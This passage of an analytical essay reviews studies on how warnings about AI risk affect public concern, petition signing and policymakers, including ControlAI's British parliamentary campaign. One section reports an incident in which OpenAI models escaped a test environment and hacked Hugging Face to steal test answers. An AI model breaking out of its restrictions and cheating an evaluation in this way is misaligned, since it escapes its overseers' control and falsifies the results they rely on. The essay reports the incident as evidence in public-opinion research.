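| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
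| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The first row shows that the headlines had an effect. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to about one in four readers moving up by one point. Five of the six figures in the other three rows are increases, whereas we would expect drops if extinction headlines distracted people.

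The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed significance after the adjustment (p = .051). It is larger than any of the increases, but the same readers rated present harms as more likely, and the drop did not reappear in the third study, which had more participants. The simple average of −0.42 and +0.11 is about −0.15 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is probably small. Hoes and Gilardi also registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would be expected to reach the usual threshold by chance, so one stray result isn't surprising.

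Participants worried more about present harms throughout. They thought AI was less capable of causing existential harms, and less likely to cause them. But they expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, which is surprising because human extinction should score far higher than biased hiring. Some participants may have used the scale loosely or not pictured literal extinction. Campaigners may also overestimate how well people have grasped the severity of the danger. If so, it would be a mistake to describe only how the danger might reach them.

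In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The experiments support him for individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't show what happens in institutions, where extinction risk could still displace present harms in funding or on a regulator's agenda. Readers can raise their ratings of both risks, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two causes.

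### What a ranking of messages can show

Campaigners often need to choose among many messages, and testing each one on a separate experimental group would be expensive. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper method from market research called maximum difference scaling. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, a communications agency. They take the risk of extinction seriously but doubt that talking about it will build a public movement.

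Researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition.

Suppose three people see the same four messages.

| | Most compelling | Least compelling |
|---|---|---|
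| Ann | Jobs | Extinction |
| Ben | Children | Extinction |
| Cara | Jobs | Weapons |

In the simplest form of scoring, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as the most compelling and loses one each time someone picks it as the least. The researcher then divides the total by the number of times the message appeared. The jobs message scores 2/3, children 1/3, weapons −1/3 and extinction −2/3. Making people choose is useful because many would call all four messages important on an ordinary rating scale.

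In the real test, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality, mental health and extinction did worse. Extinction had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores are fairly precise because each of the 18 messages was shown roughly 3,500 times. Each person saw 60 messages, so they saw each one about 3.3 times on average. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why extinction did worse than jobs.

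But the scores do not measure whether any message works. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores in the example would add up to zero whether all four messages worked well or none worked at all. The following two hypothetical cases both assume that 20% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message.

| Message | Would sign in world A | Would sign in world B | Place in the ranking in both |
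|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 32% | 21% | 1 |
| Children | 31% | 20% | 2 |
| Weapons | 30% | 19% | 3 |
| Extinction | 29% | 12% | 4 |

In hypothetical world A, the extinction message raises signing by 9 percentage points, nearly as much as the best message, while in world B it lowers signing by 8 points. If people prefer the messages in the same order in both worlds, their choices and the resulting scores will be the same too. A campaigner could use the extinction message in world A but should drop it in world B. She needs a comparison group that saw no message to tell which world she is in.

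Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go too far when they call messages about extinction ineffective. Their test supports only the conclusion that Americans who compare these messages side by side find the ones about extinction less compelling. It also relies on people to predict what would move them to act, which they may do badly. For example, Extinction Rebellion's focus groups preferred polite advertisements, but advertisements phrased as commands got more clicks.

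Three messages per theme is also a small sample. The average for mental health was low largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that line, people picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Other messages about extinction might have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of presentation.

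They give three psychological reasons to expect warnings of extinction to fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly for AI. The first reason fits poorly with the Oxford dissertation, in which the most frightening article raised perceived risk the most. The third reason has more support, since stories about particular victims worked better than statistics.

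### From concern to a signature

If jobs are the most compelling theme, a message about jobs should get people to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. The economists, funded by the Italian province of Bolzano, randomly assigned people to read either nothing or a statement about automation and AI that the researchers had written and attributed to a politician. The statement promised new jobs, warned of fewer and worse jobs, or described both possibilities. Participants could then choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, or sign none.

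The pessimistic statement was a warning about jobs, the strongest theme in the American ranking. It increased the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by 3 to 3.5 points, from 45%.

Fatigue could be part of the explanation, as it was for tree planting in the 63-country climate experiment. People who got a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and about four in ten made at least one mistake. The comparison group had no statement to read or questions to answer. If the extra work lowered willingness by a few points among everyone who got a statement, the pessimistic statement may have raised it by about as much.

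Across all the groups, about 43% of participants chose a petition they said they would sign, but only about 3% signed one. The link appeared only at the end of the survey, which must have reduced the number of signatures. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so they don't know whether any statement affected whether people signed.

About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered again, and the statements no longer had a detectable effect on the policies they wanted. The follow-up was large enough to have a good chance of detecting the pessimistic statement's effect if it had lasted in full, so the effect had probably faded. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had also given people other things to think about.

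A March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, the group that studied Just Stop Oil, tested much more directly which AI harms mobilise people. The lab registered its plans in advance and measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms. On the lab's index of the results, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

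A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scored the harms relative to the most mobilising one. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act to prevent it. It also doesn't necessarily mean that extinction moves people one-seventh as much as environmental damage, because that depends on where the scale starts. Suppose 29% of people signed a petition after reading about the environment and 25% after reading about extinction. If the scale starts at zero signatures, extinction scores 86. If it starts at 24%, extinction scores 20. The harms rank in the same order either way, but a campaigner would care a great deal whether choosing extinction over the environment lost her 4 signatures per 100 people or 25, and the score alone doesn't show which.

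The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, describes splitting participants into eight groups that would read about different harms. This is clearly better than asking people to rank the harms, because nobody has to judge extinction beside a story about jobs. If the trial kept to eight groups, each had about 430 people, and the margin of error on the difference in signing rates between two harms would be about 6 percentage points. Differences between neighbouring harms on the index could therefore easily be due to chance.

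More than a quarter of participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with 3% in the three-country experiment. The two studies differed in country, year, petition and procedure, so the British texts weren't necessarily eight times as persuasive. The gap shows that "signed a petition" can describe very different levels of effort and commitment.

Some anecdotal evidence supports the environment ranking first. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes a march of about 300 people in London in early 2026, then the largest AI protest in Britain, where people often brought up data centres and their water use. However, a group coordinating protests against data centres the same weekend supported the organisers, so the crowd was bound to include people who cared about data centres.

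### A public talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a March 2026 event that lasted about an hour, far longer than the few seconds a reader gives a headline. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

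About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only jump from 50% (the 40–60% range) to 70% (the 60–80% range). The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 did not move.

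| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, as we would expect if much of the effect came from hearing the arguments for the first time. The experts' decline comes from just two people. Participants also reported their earlier knowledge only after the talk, when those who had just learned a lot might decide they had known very little before.

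Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting explanation as under the assumption that people were equally likely to move up or down. This rules out chance fairly well but leaves other explanations. The study had no control group, so we don't know how people would have answered the same questions after an hour on another subject. Some may have given the answer the speaker clearly hoped for, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if people who weren't convinced were more likely to leave, the average change among those who stayed overstates the change across the whole group.

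The audience was also far from typical. Before anyone spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to attend a talk about AI extinction risk are probably more open to the idea than people who don't. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than a larger sample at his next talk.

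### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Most warnings about catastrophic AI risk rely on authority, since nobody can point to a past catastrophe. The heads of AI companies seem like good witnesses because they know the technology and have a financial reason to praise it. In July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compared such testimony with a real event. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups.

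In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported the policies in the script whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a switch to turn off an AI in a crisis.

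For the second round, in mid-August, Engagious replaced the executives in the script with a story about a group of OpenAI models. As Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes, the models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Most participants had not heard the story, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, people stopped dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering, and the story had a "sizable persuasive effect".

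An incident may persuade conservatives when executives cannot, because it doesn't require them to trust anyone in Silicon Valley. Listeners may also reasonably doubt that a model would ever break out of its restrictions, and one case is enough to show that it can happen. The case is much weaker evidence that a model could or would kill people, since these models were trying to cheat on a test. A campaigner who moves quickly from the break-in to extinction leaves the audience to fill in most of the argument.

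The comparison between the two rounds is only suggestive, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored better, and it admitted that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film. Participants in the second round responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The admission may have made some of them less sceptical before they heard about Hugging Face. Engagious does not give the size of the groups or name a client. A few dozen people in a discussion can also easily influence one another.

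Other evidence that incidents matter comes from internet searches. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement in May 2023, but that the international summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and linked it to his conversations with a chatbot. This pattern suggests that Raine's death did more to interest people in regulation than years of statements about human extinction, though Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile, and people who search for a policy don't necessarily support it.

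But incidents may lead people to want protection only against the harm they have just seen. Parents who read about Adam Raine may want age limits on chatbots, which would not stop a model from escaping a test. The Hugging Face story is closer to the catastrophe that campaigners fear. Engagious also presented it after harms that people already recognised, such as job losses and data centres, and before the more distant dangers. Nobody has tested whether the story would work as well if people did not hear about the familiar harms first.

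### Real conflicts and different measurements

Several of these results seem to conflict on whether campaigners should mention extinction at all, mostly because the researchers measured different things and made different comparisons.

| Test | Who ran or paid for it | What people did | Result for warnings of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | University of Zurich | Rated the danger | Raised perceived risk, compared with no headlines |
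| Johanna | Oxford student, with a grant from Lightspeed Grants | Rated the danger and policies | Raised perceived risk and support for regulation, compared with the control group |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Seismic Foundation and partners | Chose between messages | Last of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | The lab, which relies on foundations and donors | Said whether they would act, and could sign a petition | Last of the harms tested |
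| Kestin and Soares | A Harvard physicist and the speaker | Estimated the danger twice | Average estimate rose by 6 points, with no control group |
| Engagious | A research firm, client not named | Reacted to a script in a group | More convincing with a real incident than with executives' warnings |

A message can raise concern compared with no message and still do worse than other messages. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction headlines with no headlines, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction messages with messages about jobs and children. Both results are consistent with world A above, where every message works and extinction works a little less well. They are also consistent with a world where extinction headlines frighten people but don't get anyone to sign a petition. To tell which is true, a campaigner would need to compare the number of signatures after an extinction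 message with the number after no message.

The results for jobs are harder to reconcile. Jobs ranked first in the American study but scored only 58 in Britain, well behind the environment. Trippenbach and colleagues had no environmental theme, so jobs might have come second in America too if people had been able to choose water and electricity. The Americans were also comparing short messages, whereas the British read about a harm and then said what they would do. In Trippenbach's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. That could explain why a theme can rank first when people compare messages but lead to less action than its rank suggests.

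The AI risk that ranks first can depend on the question asked, even within one group's research. Transformer reports that in work by Social Change Lab, autonomous weapons ranked first for making the public see AI as a threat, but the environment ranked first for willingness to act. People may find autonomous weapons more frightening than data centres but be readier to oppose a data centre, because it is in a specific place and they can object to it at a planning meeting.

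The evidence on credibility is more consistent. Readers of the Oxford dissertation's most frightening article found it less believable, and the conservatives in Engagious's first round found the script speculative. Both groups seem to have doubted the danger more than they resented hearing about it. Reactance research would suggest softening the tone, but people who doubt the danger may need better evidence instead. The Hugging Face story supplied some without softening the message.

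Most of the people who ran these tests had a stake in the outcome, though their interests differed. Soares wants his talks to persuade people. The Seismic Foundation published its ranking to support a strategy built on jobs and children. Social Change Lab told donors that its results would help AI safety campaigners, but that gave it no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last. It also registered its plans in advance, which left it less room to choose an analysis that produced the results it wanted. The lab had raised about $240,000 in a year for its work on AI, climate and animals, from donors that included the Climate Emergency Fund. Hoes and Gilardi also registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data, so anyone who doubts their conclusion about distraction can check the analysis.

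## What moves policymakers

The experiments on AI warnings mostly measured what the public believed or signed. But only governments can force AI companies to do anything, so campaigners also need to reach policymakers. They can brief policymakers directly, or persuade voters and rely on them to pressure their representatives. Both routes can fail, because legislators may not notice what voters want, and a politician who believes a briefing may have no power to act on it.

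### Emails to 7,300 legislators

In late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, two Purdue University researchers and an AI think tank emailed every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 in all. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment, which randomly varied the emails. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a comparison group got only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics.

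The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended a webinar. The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports relative increases in engagement of 28% for expert information and 34% for stories, compared with the plain description. If 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others, so a campaigner has little reason to prefer one over the other.

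Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethics as in competition. Offices responded more in states that had not yet passed any laws on AI, which suggests that contacting legislators early helps. They also responded more in legislatures with plenty of staff and long sessions, although those with few staff presumably need the information more.

A click shows that somebody in the office was curious, but not how the legislator will vote. Also, none of the emails focused on extinction. Stories can interest legislators without persuading them. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Similarly, the gloomy article in the 63-country climate experiment made doubters more willing to share a post but less willing to support climate policies.

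Experiments that measure legislators' positions have been less encouraging than the one that measured clicks. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found an effect of lobbying. A legislature has at most a few hundred members, so experiments like these can easily miss a modest effect. The results are still a reason for campaigners to doubt that a good briefing will change a legislator's position.

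A briefing may also influence legislators who did not attend it. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that when legislators join a new committee in the middle of a term, the colleagues who usually co-sponsor bills with them start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. A campaigner with time for only a few meetings may therefore do best to brief the people whom others already follow on technology.

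### How officials handle uncertain evidence

Most senior politicians rely on officials to summarise research rather than reading it themselves. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested how well such people do this. Its 400 participants came mainly from workshops and the headquarters of two development banks. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff or researchers.

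Participants first estimated how much a programme, such as school meals, would raise school enrolment, and how likely other results were. They then saw hypothetical studies with better or worse results than they expected, shown with a narrow margin of error, a wide one or none, and gave their estimates again.

Statistical theory gives a formula for how far the policymakers should have moved their estimates. If *m* is the old estimate and *y* is the study's result, the new estimate should be *m* + *k*(*y* − *m*). The weight *k* is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 4. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, *k* is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and she should now expect 3 points. If the study's standard deviation is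 2, *k* is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and she should expect only 2.4.

Participants responded more to good news than to bad, with about twice the odds of moving more than halfway to a new result when it was better than they expected. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the margin of error, though this was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a typical participant would expect a gain of 4.5 points where the evidence justified 4.1, and would be too sure of it. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how they responded to new evidence.

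The experiment concerned programmes that people hoped would work, so it doesn't show how officials respond to news of a danger. If they also discount bad news about dangers, a warning will move them less than it should.

Officials do take some account of uncertainty, however. In another part of the experiment, participants divided real money between two programmes and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide margins of error for a programme gave it 8.4 percentage points less and gave research 5.7 points more. Similarly, a campaigner who wants a law and is honest about the uncertainty of AI risk might get funding for research instead.

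People took better account of a study's precision when they saw the number of participants instead of a confidence interval. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) found that Brazilian mayors would pay to learn research findings, changed their beliefs when they did, and valued larger studies more. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies and those from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over weaker designs. Campaigners can give a sample size for a test of how often AI models break their restrictions, though not for human extinction. Officials may find such a test easier to use than an expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

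### What legislators think voters want

Voters can influence a legislator only if she has some idea of what they think. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of 101 senior congressional aides, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors who advise members on how to vote. More than 80% said constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to their advice. But when the researchers compared the aides' guesses with polling estimates for their own districts or states, 91% had underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% had underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Support for the emissions limits ranged from 50% to 82% depending on the district.

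Fewer than one in ten of the aides contacted took part, but a much larger survey found a similar error. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 politicians about nine issues. State politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were.

Aides also misjudge public opinion in the direction of their own views. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing Barack Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. The Niskanen Center describes the same habit among unelected officials, lobbyists and people in the media, who assume that the public agrees with them more than it does.

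Aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups also guessed less accurately. In an experiment within the survey, aides thought a letter from businesses represented their constituents better than a letter from ordinary constituents did. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also estimated that about 45% of aides had changed their minds about a bill after a group donated to their boss. Because few would admit this directly, the researchers used a list experiment, in which half the participants count how many statements on a list apply to them and the other half do the same with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the average counts estimates the share to whom the sensitive statement applies. With only about 50 aides in each half, the estimate could easily be 20 points too high or too low.

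Offering legislators accurate polls may not correct their misperceptions of public opinion. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state and other sitting legislators to look at data on their constituents' views. In one experiment 11% looked, and in the other 2.3% did. They found that the legislators who looked became no more accurate about those views.

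An earlier experiment in New Mexico was more successful. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson polled residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Coppock (2014) points out in *Information Spillovers* that they may have passed the results on to colleagues who weren't sent any, in which case a simple comparison of the two halves would understate the effect.

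Differences in timing and effort may explain the two experiments' results. The New Mexico legislators received a few figures about proposals they were about to vote on, while those in Kalla and Porter's experiment had to look up figures on issues that might not come up for months. If so, a campaigner with a good poll on AI should break it down by district and deliver it shortly before a vote.

Congressional staff told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that they log every message by subject and position, and often include the totals when they recommend how to vote. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, reports that offices also seek out opinions, so the totals partly reflect whom they asked. Because staff count messages, the letters in the American climate megastudy are a more useful outcome than most of the others it measured. Wide but quiet support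 for AI regulation could go unnoticed. The 80% of British adults who want laws to make AI safer would add nothing to such a log unless some of them wrote in. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that American state legislators respond to national politicians as well as constituents, and that politically engaged partisans influence them most.

### Rules instead of leaflets on radon

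Governments have regulated radon even though few voters worry about it. *Suggestions for Improvements in National Radon Control Strategies of Member States* (Mc Laughlin, Gutierrez-Villanueva and Perko, 2022) concludes that half a century of advice has led to very little voluntary action. In a high-radon part of Belgium, 75% of people said they knew about the gas, but only 15% had tested for it, reduced it or built in some protection. According to the paper, a growing number of specialists think governments should consider making more of these measures compulsory.

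European Union law already does so for new buildings. A 2013 directive requires member states to keep radon out of them and to set a reference level of no more than 300 becquerels per cubic metre. To implement this, Spain's building code divides the affected municipalities into two zones. Builders in the lower-risk zone must install a barrier against the gas, and those in the higher-risk zone must add a second form of protection. Mc Laughlin and colleagues object to calling indoor radon natural, since the level in a house depends on how it was designed and built. Officials can therefore regulate builders instead of trying to persuade each householder with a leaflet.

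The best evidence on what such rules achieve comes from Norway, which introduced radon limits for new buildings in 2010. *Significant reduction in indoor radon in newly built houses* (Finne et al., 2019) compared random samples of new homes from before and after the change. Average radon in detached houses fell from 76 to 40 becquerels per cubic metre, and the share above 200 fell from 7.6% to 2.5%. Builders may also have changed their methods for other reasons, but a fall this large in a few years is hard to explain without the rules.

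That means about 51 fewer houses in every 1,000 had a radon level above 200, and their owners didn't have to do anything. Under the earlier assumptions about high readings and repairs, the most successful Irish letter would lead to only about 13 repairs per 1,000 households, even if everyone who requested a test completed it. The Irish letters also went only to high-radon areas, while the Norwegian figures cover the whole country. Taxes and smoke-free laws have a similar advantage over anti-smoking advertisements.

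But building rules do not help existing homes, and most building codes do not require anyone to measure radon in finished houses, so a badly fitted barrier can go unnoticed. House sales offer a way to reach older homes. Mc Laughlin and colleagues suggest that banks could ask for proof of an acceptable radon level before lending, and say that parts of the United States have used a similar approach for decades. Nobody has shown how many lives this would save, though people are more likely to test for radon and make repairs when they get information about it during a sale.

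Workplaces are easier to regulate than homes because employers have a legal duty to protect their staff. When a school reduces radon for its teachers, it also protects the pupils. Parents usually welcome the reduction and often lobby for it, yet many never test their own homes nearby. People who ignore advice about their own behaviour may still support a rule that requires an institution to act.

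Mc Laughlin and colleagues also suggest that campaigns might achieve more by lobbying politicians than by addressing the public. They offer no trial to support this, and one of them works for a company that sells radon measurements. But the European rules show that officials can act on an invisible, delayed harm before the public becomes alarmed. The remedy was cheap and familiar to builders, which probably helped.

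### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit, has tried briefing policymakers directly on a large scale. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans, because it thinks they could cause human extinction. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, posted by lgonza, gives the most detailed account of its British campaign. The post's two writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

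ControlAI started approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024, with about three staff members and no existing contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed the campaign's statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI also says it has briefed the Prime Minister's office.

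About half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed after it. MPs who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so briefings might persuade a smaller share of all MPs. A fair test would offer briefings to a random half of a list of MPs and compare how many signed in each half.

A rough comparison also suggests that briefings won more signatures per contact than voters' emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The briefings produced about one signature for every two politicians. But an email takes a supporter a few minutes and a briefing takes skilled staff much longer, and some emails may have helped to secure briefings.

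The signatures of 125 politicians on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* are good evidence of support for regulation, but weaker evidence of belief in catastrophic AI risk. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A politician could sign this because he worries about cyberattacks and thinks governments should keep their promises, without believing that AI might kill everyone.

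They are even weaker evidence of support for a ban. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. The bill would create criminal offences to enforce a ban on developing superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

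Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as giving ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May 2026. The campaign had also led to two House of Lords debates, but none of this had changed the law when Sobel introduced his bill.

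Earlier British campaigns show that parliamentarians' signatures don't reliably lead to laws. lgonza counts 246 parliamentarians who backed Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill over five and a half years, but attributes no law to the campaign. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005, got 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, to sign a motion for a climate bill, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. The Big Ask also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a government willing to put the bill on its agenda. ControlAI gathered signatures faster than most of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, but only about 7% of MPs are signatories.

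Ministers decide on government bills, and they hear mostly from companies. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. If ministers judge public opinion as congressional aides do, this imbalance could also distort their idea of what the public wants. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians were already calling for binding rules, but Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that the government still said existing rules were sufficient.

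ControlAI has since recruited people with more political experience. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, is leading its effort there. The emphasis on national security may suit this audience, judging by what MPs say about one another.

### What MPs think persuades MPs

*Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the communications consultancy Teneo, gives the results of a survey of 102 MPs that Teneo commissioned in early 2026. The survey gave MPs six arguments against increasing the use of AI in Britain and asked which would be most persuasive to MPs. It also asked roughly 2,000 members of the public which of the six was the most important drawback of AI.

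| Argument against AI | MPs: most persuasive to MPs | Public: most important drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | 31% | 22% |
| Unpredictable harms | 29% | 24% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17% | 15% |
| Damage to creative industries | 10% | 13% |
| Use of electricity and other resources | 8% | 6% |
| Surveillance and bias | 5% | 11% |

Teneo combines the first two rows under "safety and security", which 59% of MPs chose (calculated before rounding). This very broad category covers both fraud, a familiar crime, and unpredictable harms, the argument that AI is outpacing regulation and might do large-scale or irreversible damage. Only the second is close to catastrophic AI risk, and it doesn't mention extinction. With 102 MPs, the margin of error is about 8 points, so we can't tell from the survey which of the two they find more persuasive.

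Social Change Lab found a very different order among the British public, where environmental harm did most to make people willing to act. However, Teneo asked MPs to predict how their colleagues would react, and people often predict badly what will persuade others. In Teneo's own experiment with the public, for example, a message saying that AI can be developed safely scored well for credibility and relevance, but support for AI was 45% both among people who read it and among people who read nothing.

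Still, the survey gives campaigners some reason to present AI to MPs as a security problem. Labour and Conservative MPs both ranked the two safety arguments first, although only 21 Conservatives took part. Teneo advises companies on winning support, and its report tells the industry how to promote AI, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate MPs' concern about safety. It did have a motive to tell technology firms that they misread politicians and need help.

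### A proposed ban in Congress

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so this one shows that two politicians wanted a ban, but not that voters had pushed them into it or that a particular warning had persuaded them.

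Before the bill appeared, Pinsent Masons gave it little chance because Republicans controlled Congress and the Trump administration favoured AI development. Democrats then won both houses in November. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If that is right, Congress may become more receptive to public concern about AI mainly because voters were angry about other things.

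The parties' positions could matter more from now on. Schiff observes in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early American policymaking on AI looked bipartisan, but that later developments have put this in doubt. Climate change shows that public opinion can polarize once one party's leaders adopt a cause. ControlAI's cross-party list of supporters offers some protection against this in Britain, but both sponsors of the American ban are from the left.

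A bill's sponsors also affect whether it passes. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a study of AI bills in American states, found that bills were more likely to become law when they had more co-sponsors and when their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Sanders and Casar had neither Congress nor the president on their side in September 2026. From January 2027 their allies will control Congress, but the bill will still need Trump's signature.

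## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

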